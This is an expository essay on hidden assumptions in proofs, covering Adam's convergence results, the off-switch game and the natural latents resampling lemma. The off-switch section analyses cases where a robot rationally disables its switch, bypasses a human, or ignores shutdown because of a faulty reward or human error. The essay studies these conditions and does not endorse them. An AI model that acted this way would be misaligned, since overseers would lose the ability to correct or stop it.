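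This conclusion is weaker than the one Kingma and Ba wanted. It concerns the best point visited rather than the average loss, and a critical point may not be a minimum. But it holds without assuming bounded gradients or convexity.

A large β2 helps because v_t then hardly changes during one pass through the n batches. Adam therefore divides every batch's contribution by nearly the same number, so the contributions keep their relative sizes and add up to roughly the direction of the full gradient. In the three-slope example with C = 3 and β1 = 0, the net movement per cycle changes sign as β2 rises past about 0.47. At β2 = 0.999 the net movement is −0.52 times the step size, so Adam goes to −1, as it should.

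At β2 = 0.999, Adam converges on this problem even though √v_t/α_t still decreases after every large gradient once t exceeds about 1,400. Convergence here therefore does not require the condition that the 2014 proof used without stating it. Reddi and colleagues had already noted that their analysis could allow violations of this condition that are neither too large nor too frequent.

The two results are compatible. Reddi and colleagues show that no pair (β1, β2) with β1 < √β2 works for all problems, while Zhang and colleagues show that for each class of problems, some pairs work. Their threshold for β2 rises towards 1 as the number of batches n grows, so for any fixed β2 there are classes with too many batches for their theorem to apply. As in Seidel's analysis of Cauchy's proof, the conclusion depends on whether one quantity may depend on another, in this case whether the pair may depend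 on the class of problems.

It is less clear whether this answers the practical objection from Reddi and colleagues that tuning β1 and β2 to each problem, perhaps separately for every parameter, defeats the purpose of an adaptive method. In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), an extended version of the 2022 work, Zhang, Li and colleagues reply that one β2 is enough for all parameters and that it should be higher for smaller batches. In the experiments they cite on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β2 was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above.

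These experiments support the direction of the advice but not the threshold. In the 2026 version, when training draws batches at random with replacement, 1 − β2 must be no larger than a constant times (1 − β1ⁿ)/n⁵. For 60,000 images in batches of 128, n is 469 and n⁵ is about 2 × 10¹³. Unless the constant is enormous, the default of 0.999 is far below the proven threshold. Zhang and colleagues call the threshold sufficient and don't claim that it is tight. So the theorem shows that a safe β2 exists for each class, but it doesn't show that the settings people use are safe.

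### A counterexample of period three for every setting

The 2018 examples required β1 < √β2, and their slopes grew without limit as β1 or β2 approached 1. This left open whether the theorem might hold when β1 ≥ √β2, or with a fixed bound on the slopes.

Heilman and Mohanty showed that it doesn't. For all β1 and β2 in [0, 1) and every ε, the slopes 2 + δ, −1, −1 send Adam to +1 if δ is small enough, and the average regret then tends to 2δ/3. Their proof starts from δ = 0, where the three slopes cancel and every point of the interval is equally good. The three settled values of m_t also add up to zero. But v_t is largest at the step with the positive slope, so Adam shrinks the one push towards −1 more than the two pushes towards +1, and the net movement is towards +1. This movement changes continuously with δ, so it is still towards +1 for slightly positive δ, when −1 is the only optimum. The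 same idea works for a random order of slopes and for several other optimizers, including AdamW and Muon.

This does little to undermine the reply by Zhang and colleagues, even though there are only three batches and their slopes never exceed 3, because δ has to be very small. For the default β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas require δ to be below about 0.00005. Adam still ends up at the worst point of the interval, but all points are almost equally good at such a small δ, so the average regret there is at most about 0.000035 per step. With β2 = 0.95, a common choice for language models, the limit on δ is about 0.003.

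Leaving aside the restriction to an interval, the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues handle this case in one of two ways, depending on D0. The average of the three slopes is δ/3, and their squares add up to a little more than 6. If D0 = 0, then D1 must be at least about 54/δ², so fixing D1 in advance excludes very small δ. If D0 is above 6, the class can include every δ, but then the theorem guarantees only a gradient near zero, and a gradient of δ/3 is already near zero. The theorem relies on D0 and D1 being fixed before β2.

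Heilman and Mohanty also checked a theorem in the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which describes settings that make unconstrained Adam diverge to infinity. Its example joins a straight line to a parabola at x = −1, with a free constant a, but the pieces meet only if a = 1. The proof for a = 1 also seems to require β1 < √(1 − β2), so it doesn't cover all settings. Heilman and Mohanty consider these faults fixable and suggest a replacement example.

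### What current convergence theorems assume

Recent theorems replace the missing monotonicity condition in different ways, and their assumptions aren't ranked from strong to weak along a single scale.

Many convergence proofs for Adam assume bounded gradients or points that stay in a bounded region. Zhang and colleagues object that this rules out in advance failures in which Adam diverges to infinity. They are right about those failures, but bounded gradients don't rule out the three-slope example, in which the gradients never exceed 3. They also criticize bounds proportional to 1/ε, such as one by Défossez and colleagues from 2022. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, such a bound includes a factor of 100 million.

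Other proofs assume that the batch gradients vary around the full gradient by a bounded amount. This assumption fails even for some simple least-squares problems, where the variation grows with the distance from the solution. The 2026 theorem of Zhang and colleagues allows the variation to grow with the full gradient. It still requires the limit L on how fast gradients change, the condition β1 < √β2 and the problem-dependent threshold for β2. They report that several proofs from 2024 and 2025 instead require β1 and β2 to depend on the total number of training steps, a choice practitioners rarely make.

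*Simple Convergence Proof of Adam From a Sign-like Descent Perspective* (2025) also relaxes the limit L. It assumes "generalized p-affine variance" and "(L0, L1, q)-smoothness", which let both the noise and the curvature of the loss grow with the gradient.

*Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) analyzes AMSGrad under different assumptions. It assumes that the loss has the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat the loss can be near a critical point, and that the gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate within every bounded region. The step sizes must shrink like n^(−ν), where n now counts steps and 3/4 < ν ≤ 1, which excludes the original theorem's schedule α/√t. The result also assumes that the parameters stay bounded. This is a condition on the run of the algorithm rather than on the loss, so a user cannot check it before training.

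Only one of these recent results gives an exact condition for Adam to succeed, and it covers a narrow class of problems. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), as Heilman and Mohanty summarize it, proves that for strongly convex quadratic losses with random data, Adam converges to the true minimizer if and only if the distribution of the data is symmetric. The slopes 3, −1, −1 suggest why symmetry matters. Their average is positive, but two of the three are negative, and Adam gives the rare large one too little weight. Symmetry is therefore necessary as well as sufficient within that class, but nobody has shown that the thresholds on β2 in the general theorems are necessary.

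## The off-switch game: weakening one assumption at a time

The off-switch theorem, from AI safety, has a correct four-line proof, unlike Cauchy's proof and the Adam proof, which each contained a step that did not follow. How far each assumption can be weakened before the conclusion fails is an open question. It matters because people would like to apply the theorem to machines that only roughly meet its assumptions.

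A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that is unsure what people want, and proves that it has a reason to leave the switch alone. Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U, which is negative if the action does harm. The robot tries to maximize value for the human, but it has only a probability distribution over the possible values of U. It has three options:

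- **Act** without asking, for example by disabling the switch first. The result is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is worth 0.
- **Defer**, by proposing the action and waiting. The human, who knows U, either allows the action, which is worth U, or stops the robot, which is worth 0.

Suppose U is +3 or −1 with equal probability. Acting is worth 1 on average. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when U is +3 and stops it when U is −1, so deferring is worth 1.5 on average, 0.5 more than acting.

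### Where each assumption enters

The theorem says that the gain from deferring is never negative:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0.

1. A rational human who knows U allows the action exactly when U ≥ 0. Deferring therefore produces max(U, 0).
2. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0.
3. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.
4. Deferring is therefore worth at least as much as the better of the other two options.

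Step 1 uses almost all of the proof's assumptions: the human is rational, she knows U, asking her does not itself reduce utility, and the robot can't overturn her decision.

The proof doesn't use the robot's uncertainty, which matters only for the theorem's second claim, that the gain is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0. The proof also doesn't assume that the robot's prior is correct, because step 3 works for any distribution.

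The trace also shows how to weaken the assumption that the human is rational. If she follows any rule at all, the gain from deferring is the smaller of −E[U·1(stop)] and E[U·1(allow)]. So deferring is optimal if, on average, the action would do no good when she stops it and no harm when she allows it. As with Markov's inequality, this is the mildest condition because it is just the conclusion rearranged, but we can still use it to see what to look for in a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

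### Changing one assumption at a time

The table changes one assumption at a time in the example. In the last row, the values are the robot's own estimates.

| Change | Acting | Deferring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The robot knows that U = +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Asking costs c | 1 | 1.5 − c | 0.5 − c |
| The human decides wrongly with probability ε | 1 | 1.5 − 2ε | 0.5 − 2ε |
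| The human knows only the odds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot wrongly puts 99% on +3 | 2.96 | 2.97 | 0.01 |

Without uncertainty, the robot has no reason to prefer either disabling the switch or keeping it. A cost matters only if it exceeds 0.5. A rational human who knows only the odds allows the action every time, so asking her changes nothing. The mistaken robot still prefers to defer, but only by a very small margin.

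If the human errs with probability ε, deferring is worth ½·3·(1 − ε) − ½·ε = 1.5 − 2ε, which drops below 1 when ε exceeds 0.25. Above this threshold, the robot would still expect the action to do good after the human says stop. Its estimate of U would then be 3ε − (1 − ε) = 4ε − 1, which is positive when ε exceeds 0.25.

### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a human who errs less often when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. They also assumed the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, which is a tractability assumption as defined earlier.

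Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, keep the free question and the final say for the human. They drop the normal distribution, the formula for her errors and her rationality. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that U ≥ 0, the average value of U when it is non-negative (e₊) and when it is negative (e₋), and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case (r₊ and r₋). Deferring is worth

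P(U ≥ 0)·r₊·e₊ + P(U < 0)·(1 − r₋)·e₋.

The published theorem misprints the factor 1 − r₋ in this formula as r₋, although the last line of its proof has the right factor. In the example, if the human never errs, the printed version gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which wrongly makes deferring no better than acting. The corollary that follows is also wrong. Under it, the robot prefers acting when a certain sum is positive, but neither term can be positive, so the robot would never prefer acting, however bad the human's judgement.

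Under the corrected formula, deferring to a human who approves everything is worth exactly as much as acting. Deferring can be worth less than acting only if the human stops good actions. In the example, if she makes no other mistake, she can stop up to a third of the good actions before the robot does better by acting.

How much human error is tolerable depends heavily on how confident the robot already is. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops deferring once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, Rob would still expect booking to be worth about +2.8 after hearing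 "no".

Deferring also differs from learning here. If a robot updates its beliefs correctly and maximizes expected value, listening never lowers that value, because the robot can ignore a "no" it considers unreliable. Deferring can lower it, because the robot then has to obey the "no" anyway.

Let p be the probability the robot gives to +3 in the example. For p of at least 1/4, the tolerable error rate is (1 − p)/(1 + 2p), which is 25% at p = 0.5, 3.6% at p = 0.9 and 0.3% at p = 0.99. Any belief that leaves both signs possible has some positive error rate that is safe, but no single positive rate is safe for all such beliefs. So it matters whether the belief or the error rate is chosen first, just as the order of choice mattered in the results on Adam.

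*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives the exact boundary for the original model of human error. If the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the robot defers exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). Doubling β halves the range of means for which the robot defers, and doubling σ quadruples it.

Neth also argues that the theorem assumes the robot maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Robots that lack either property can rationally refuse free information. The general theorem on the value of information, to which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result, does rely on both assumptions, but the four-line proof needs less. With a perfect human, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for *every* value of U, so any decision rule that respects this comparison permits deferring,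 and the robot doesn't have to update its beliefs. Neth's two assumptions start to matter when the human's answers can mislead, as they can in practice.

### A rational human who sees less

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops only the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. It still assumes that the human is perfectly rational, that asking the human carries no penalty, that the human and the AI share the same payoffs, and that the prior is correct.

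In their main example, a human wants a robot to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The robot knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always defers, the human's best rule is to stop the code on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only on modern code, while the human follows the same rule, the average payoff rises to 7/4. In the best plan, the robot therefore bypasses a rational human half the time.

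Only step 1 of the proof fails. Someone who knew both facts would get max(U, 0), which averages 2. The human knows one of them, so she can only choose what is best on average given her version.

Garber and colleagues also found that the theorem still holds under a weaker condition than the human knowing U. If the robot's observation adds no information about the situation beyond what the human's provides, then some optimal plan has the robot always defer.

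Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the robot does better by running one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Communication has the same problem. In the file example, a single message that says "legacy" or "modern" tells the human everything they were missing, and always deferring is then worth the full 2. In general, if the robot can report everything it observes, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. But when communication is limited, allowing more of it can make the robot defer less. For any number of available messages, Garber and colleagues can construct a game in which one extra message takes the robot from always deferring to almost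 never deferring. The extra message lets the pair carry out the action in a better set of cases, but doing so may require the robot to act alone in most of them.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the theorem was for. Extra messages never lower the best achievable payoff, so a designer who wants the human to get good outcomes has lost nothing, but one who wants a working off switch has lost almost all of the theorem's guarantee.

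### A robot with the wrong reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave the robot a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot has the right formula in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a sign error makes it use 2 + 52θ.

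The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases θ is also 1 and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her average. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so she expects to lose overall whatever she does.

A shutdown command doesn't help, because shutting down is wrong under the faulty formula for either value of θ. The robot therefore treats the command as one of the rare slips it expects from the human and carries on. Hard-coding obedience helps because the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown, which gives her 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the point where the command takes effect will do so, and the loss returns.

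Carey keeps the assumptions that the odds for θ are correct and that the human is nearly rational, but drops the assumption that the reward function is correct. The first shutdown example also changes a rule of the game by letting the robot decide whether to obey. In the original game, the human's decision is final. If a robot with the same sign error expected no slips in that game, it would expect her to approve, so it would see no loss in deferring, and she would stop it. The sign error causes harm in combination with the expected slips and the robot's freedom to disobey or avoid the command.

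This doesn't weaken Carey's practical argument that people need an off switch precisely for the case in which everything else has gone wrong. A guarantee that assumes an error-free reward function and prior is not much use then. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) includes the reply that this is a real problem, but every method can fail if people implement it wrongly.

### Guarantees that do not need uncertainty

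Later papers differ on how much the theorem should rest on the robot's uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) keep that assumption in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their version, the human has trouble telling apart options of nearly equal value. She first sends the robot examples of her preferences, and the robot uses a statistical model to estimate her utility from them. They find that the robot still leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems mostly behave as if their goals were settled, which would remove the source of the positive gain, but it acknowledges competing conjectures.

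Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does without uncertainty. The robot maximizes a weighted sum of five rewards: for deferring, for keeping the switch usable, for telling the truth, for avoiding irreversible effects and for the task itself. The weights α1 to α5 decrease in that order. Waiting instead of acting raises the first reward from −1 to +1, a gain of 2α1. Nayebi requires this to exceed everything that the truthfulness, caution and task rewards could lose together:

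2α1 > 2α3 + α4 + 2B·α5,

where B is the largest possible size of the task's value. In a single round, the robot then defers whatever it believes about U and however badly the human chooses.

This replaces assumptions about beliefs and about the human with assumptions about the design, namely that the task's value has a limit and that the rewards measure what they are supposed to measure. A robot built this way may defer even when deferring doesn't benefit the human. In the example, it would defer to a human who always decides wrongly, with a result worth −0.5. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other.

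Nayebi brings back two assumptions to guarantee a benefit. *Vigilance* means that the human stops the robot whenever, given what she knows, acting is worse on average than being off. *Caution* means that being off is worth at least 0 on average. A vigilant human allows an action only when it is at least as good on average as being off, and otherwise she turns the robot off, so the average is at least 0 either way.

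Vigilance is a weaker assumption than rationality, because a vigilant human may also stop good actions. The conclusion is weaker too. In the example, a human who stops everything is vigilant but gets 0, when acting would have given her 1.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) also does not rely on uncertainty about preferences, but it addresses a different question: when to call on a human with limited capacity for oversight.

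### What one-at-a-time testing misses

Each row of the table changed one assumption and kept the others exactly true. Real systems break several at once. For p of at least 1/4, the gain over acting with all the changes together is

1 − p − ε(1 + 2p) − c.

When p = 0.5, an error rate of 15% alone leaves a gain of 0.2, and so does a cost of 0.3 alone. Together they give −0.1, because each subtracts 0.3 from the same margin of 0.5. Testing them separately would miss this.

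The dependence on a correct prior is harder to see. A robot that mistakenly puts 99% on +3 still defers when there is no penalty for deferring, as the table shows. A penalty of 0.02 is trivial for a robot with the right odds, but the mistaken robot expects to gain only 0.01 from deferring, so it acts. The human then gets 1 on average instead of 1.48. The original proof never used a correct prior, but the theorem can do without one only as long as the other assumptions hold exactly.

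Uncertainty and rationality also cover for each other. If the robot is certain that U = +3 and the human is perfect, the gain is 0 and deferring is still optimal. If the robot is unsure and the human errs 20% of the time, the gain is 0.1. With both changes, deferring is worth 2.4 and acting is worth 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version: a robot that is certain of U defers only to a fully rational human. (The formula in their proof has its two cases swapped, and as printed it would never give a negative gain. The general formula for the gain gives the right result.)

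They also point out that in the game, the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, learn U some other way without reducing its payoff, and then decide. If the human never errs, this is worth 1.5, the same as deferring. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 1.3, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Neither the other source of information nor the 10% error rate would have this effect alone.

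Agrawal and colleagues give a similar example with two robots. Each controls one advertising campaign, and the same manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm gets 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each robot believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and the manager's β is 1. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, each robot would ask before launching if the other were off. But when both are on, the only stable outcome in which neither robot randomizes is that both launch without asking. This is because a robot that asks lets the manager run only the other campaign, which that robot expects to do harm.

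This failure requires both a second robot and a fallible manager. If the manager knew the true values and never erred, asking her would only add to her options, and neither robot could do better by acting, whatever it believed. A second robot also causes no trouble when the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values, because robots that defer separately then also defer together. An earlier study by Dable-Heath and colleagues, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), had obtained deference only in particular cases.

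Repairing one problem can also make another worse. Freedman and Gleave relax in turn the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that questions take none of the human's time. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot that proposes a bad action and is told "shut off" has a reason to stay on, because it might have a good action to propose next. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this. But longer games involve longer plans, which people judge less reliably. Asking about smaller steps would reduce these errors but require more questions, each of which takes up the human's time.

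In the example, the gain is −0.1 when the human misjudges a plan 30% of the time. Suppose splitting the plan into four questions cuts the chance of a wrong final decision to 5%. The gain is then 0.4 before accounting for the burden of the questions, so the repair works only if each question lowers the gain by less than 0.1.

Finally, assumptions that look harmless separately can rule each other out. Nayebi's theorem for many rounds discounts rewards by a factor γ per round. It assumes that three safety margins are each larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the five weights, with the last multiplied by B. The third margin is smaller than the fourth weight, α4. The first four weights decrease, so M is larger than 4α4. The third margin can therefore be large enough only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9.

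A reward one round away would have to count for less than a ninth of an immediate one. For the discount factors near 1 that suit long tasks, nothing satisfies all the assumptions, so the theorem is vacuous. Larger weights don't help, because M grows with them. Dropping the assumptions one at a time would not reveal this, so a reader has to look for an example that satisfies them all.

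## Natural latents: a failed proof, its counterexample and a machine-checked replacement

A reader can check the off-switch proof in a few minutes. Two researchers spent about 20 hours on the natural latents proof and believed every step. They found its hidden assumption only because a computer search kept returning a number that would be impossible if the theorem were true.

The theorem is about concepts that people and AI systems might share. Two agents can make the same predictions but represent the world differently, so one may be unable to translate its concepts into the other's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions that guarantee a translation. They treat a concept as a *latent*, a variable that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe.

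### Mediation, redundancy and their errors

Let X and Y be two observed parts of the world and L a latent. For example, X and Y could be two batches of flips of the same coin, and L the coin's unknown bias. A *natural* latent has to meet two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows L, X carries no further information about Y.
- **Redundancy:** X alone is as informative about L as X and Y together, and so is Y alone.

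The errors are measured with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which shows how badly a distribution Q stands in for the true distribution P. It is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P·log(P/Q).

Each condition amounts to a simplified formula for the joint probability of x, y and l, and its error is the divergence from that formula:

ε_med = D( P(x,y,l) ‖ P(l)·P(x|l)·P(y|l) )

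ε1 = D( P(x,y,l) ‖ P(x,y)·P(l|x) )

ε2 = D( P(x,y,l) ‖ P(x,y)·P(l|y) ).

If all three are small, L is an approximate *stochastic* natural latent. A *deterministic* natural latent has to meet a stricter redundancy condition, in which the entropies H(L|X) and H(L|Y) must be small instead of ε1 and ε2. These entropies measure how many bits of uncertainty about L remain after seeing X or Y, respectively.

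The coin's bias is a stochastic natural latent, because either large batch gives about the same estimate of it. It isn't a deterministic one, because no batch is enough to work out its tenth decimal place. Whether the coin mostly lands heads is much closer to deterministic. For batches of 1,000 flips and a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Wentworth and Lorell calculate that one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other is mostly heads. But the majority is a poor mediator, because knowing that a batch had 900 heads helps predict the next batch better than knowing only that it was mostly heads.

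Deterministic latents are attractive because they guarantee translation. Suppose X and Y each nearly determine R, and M is any latent that mediates between them. Whatever information R carries is then common to X and Y, and common information has to pass through M. In numbers,

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + H(R|X) + H(R|Y),

where ε_med is M's mediation error. So if Alice uses a deterministic natural latent, and Bob makes the same predictions with any mediating latent of his own, Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. An earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, adds that such latents are approximately unique.

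A stochastic latent gives no such guarantee. Adding the result of an unrelated coin flip to Alice's latent leaves ε_med, ε1 and ε2 unchanged, but Bob's model contains no information about the flip. Wentworth and Lorell prove that determinism is needed by letting Bob use X or Y as his latent. Each mediates perfectly, so the guarantee holds only if Alice's latent is a function of X alone and also of Y alone.

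However, deterministic latents looked rarer than stochastic ones. In the blog version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell recall that they had built an earlier paper on stochastic latents for generality, and that every result in it came with an ugly caveat. This led them to conjecture that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with errors up to ε, a deterministic one exists with errors up to a fixed multiple of ε. This is easy to show when ε = 0. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of the general case.

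### The resampling proof

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof starts from a lemma they had published separately as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025).

Resampling a latent L means discarding its value and drawing a new value L′ from the probabilities P(l|y). L′ depends only on Y, so its error ε2 is exactly zero. The lemma concerns the other redundancy error, ε1. It states that if both errors are at most ε for L, then ε1 is at most 9ε for L′.

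The rest of the proof takes a latent whose errors cannot all be improved and merges some of its values until it is a function of Y. This works only if one redundancy error is exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell told a reader of the announcement that the resampling step is "load bearing". When they had optimized latents numerically without it, the results often lacked the structure that the merging requires.

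They proved the lemma in three steps.

1. **Shrink the errors.** Let Γ equal L with probability p and otherwise be a blank symbol. This multiplies every error in the lemma by p. If the lemma fails anywhere, it therefore also fails for arbitrarily small errors, so it is enough to prove it for those.
2. **Replace the divergence.** For small errors, D(P‖Q) is approximately 2Σ(√P − √Q)², which is twice the squared *Hellinger distance*.
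3. **Use the triangle inequality.** Hellinger distance behaves like distance on a map, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Three short legs, each at most √(ε/2), connect the two distributions in the conclusion. The direct distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling it gives 9ε.

Step 2 is there because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For coins that land heads with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.51 from the first to the second and 0.14 from the second to the third, but 1.61 from the first to the third.

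### The expansion that needed Q/P near 1

Step 2 rests on a Taylor expansion. For each outcome let t = 1 − √(Q/P). The outcome then contributes

P·log(P/Q) = P·(2t + t² + ⅔t³ + …)

to the divergence. Wentworth and Lorell kept the terms in t and t² and dropped the rest, which is safe only if t is close to 0, so that Q/P is close to 1. They had shown that √P and √Q get close to each other as the errors shrink. But two tiny probabilities can be very close and still differ by a factor of a million.

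Step 1 makes outcomes rare in this way. It multiplies P and Q by the same p for every value of L, so their ratio and t stay the same however small p becomes. For a fixed P with no zero probabilities, the expansion is accurate once Q is close enough to P, but how close depends on P, and step 1 changes P. Cauchy's proof had the same kind of fault, because a quantity that had to stay fixed changed along with the others.

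A small example with two smoke detectors, X and Y, shows what goes wrong. Out of a billion readings of the pair, both sound in 1,000, each sounds alone in 10, and neither sounds in the rest. L marks a rare kind of fire that always sets off both detectors and accounts for one of the 1,000 double alarms.

The resampled L′ is sampled using only Y, so it sometimes marks a fire when Y sounds alone. Given only that X is silent, the probability of that mark is about 10⁻¹¹. Given also that Y sounds, it is about 10⁻³. The ratio is 10⁸, and each such mark contributes its natural logarithm, 18.4, to the error. The original L never marks a fire when Y sounds alone. Predicting L from Y in that case gives a small probability to a mark that doesn't occur, which adds very little to the error.

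The table gives the errors in units of 10⁻¹² nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

| | KL divergence | Twice the squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| L, either redundancy error | 9.95 | 19.9 |
| L′, error when predicted from X | 192 | 59.3 |
| Ratio | 19.3 | 3.0 |

The lemma allows a ratio of at most 9. Step 3 is correct here, because the Hellinger ratio is only 3. Step 2 fails in both directions: it doubles the error in the assumption and cuts the error in the conclusion to less than a third. Every tenfold increase in the number of silent readings adds about 2.3 to the KL ratio, so no constant can replace the 9. (The lemma also assumes that every combination of values has positive probability. Giving L a minute chance of marking a fire in the other readings satisfies this and changes the figures as little as one likes.)

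The example refutes the lemma but not the conjecture, because L's mediation error is more than a million times its redundancy errors.

With the hidden assumption stated, part of the lemma can be saved. D(P‖Q) is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance, so the lemma's two assumptions need no expansion. Only the conclusion does, and there it matters only if some value of L′ is much more probable given Y than given X. If that ratio never exceeds K, the three legs lead to a bound of

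9ε·(K ln K − K + 1)/(√K − 1)².

The bound is about 27ε for K = 10 and 157ε for the detectors, where K is 10⁸. It holds for errors of any size, so step 1 is no longer needed. It grows only with the logarithm of K, which may be why the failure was hard to notice.

### A ratio above 10 that looked like rounding error

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty themselves. When the proof appeared, they decided to work through it and improve the constant. They found the flaw after about 20 hours, according to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Gillen and Harwood, 2026).

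By then they had gone through every step of the proof and felt confident in it. Before trying to prove a tighter bound, they wanted numerical evidence that one existed, so they searched for the worst case. In October 2025 they reported under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the search had found a ratio above 10. One of them was sure this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in their code. They went back to the proof only after that, and found the expansion there.

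Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had seen similar examples and had also blamed numerical error. Their own published search had peaked at about four times the sum of the two redundancy errors, or up to 8ε. That was just under their 9ε bound, so the numbers appeared to confirm the proof.

It was reasonable to suspect rounding error, because the examples put almost all the probability on one outcome and ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. One of the later examples includes probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹, and subtracting either from 1 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives exactly 1. Gillen and Harwood switched to SymPy, which can calculate with as many digits as the user asks for, and then to Mathematica after they found that SymPy occasionally lost digits without warning.

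Wentworth and Lorell settled the matter with algebra. They let the small probabilities in the counterexample tend to zero and obtained a formula for the limiting ratio, which grows without bound as another parameter increases. Because they worked out the limit symbolically, it has no rounding error. Trying this early can save time when a calculation gives a suspicious number at the edge of machine precision.

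Gillen and Harwood pointed out that the third-order term in the expansion doesn't vanish. Wentworth and Lorell at first replied that the whole expansion is multiplied by P, which does tend to zero. But this shrinks the second-order term at the same rate, so the third-order term never becomes negligible by comparison. Within a few updates, Wentworth and Lorell agreed, and put the chance that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory at more than 80%.

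Another reader of the lemma had come close to finding the fault. This reader was suspicious of step 1, which seemed "like magic", but said that everything else made sense. Step 1 is valid, and so is the expansion in step 2 if Q/P stays near 1. The fault is that the distributions produced by step 1 need not meet that condition. A trace that checks each step in isolation can miss this.

The translation theorem in *Natural Latents* still holds despite the flaw, because the theorem assumes deterministic redundancy. But the flaw invalidates the argument that this assumption loses no generality.

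### A repair with a different measure of error

Two weeks later, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the lemma by changing the measure of error. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(U,V) = ½·D(U ‖ ½(U+V)) + ½·D(V ‖ ½(U+V)).

No probability in U is more than twice the corresponding probability in the average, so the logarithm never exceeds log 2. This removes the huge ratio from the detector example. The square root of JS, written δ here, also satisfies the triangle inequality exactly, so the proof needs no expansion and no step 1.

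Let ε1, ε2 and ε_med now be JS errors. Four distributions are involved:

- P is the original distribution of x, y and l.
- Q is P(x,y)·P(l|x), which predicts L from X.
- S is P(x,y)·P(l|y), the distribution after resampling.
- R is what S becomes when one predicts L′ from X.

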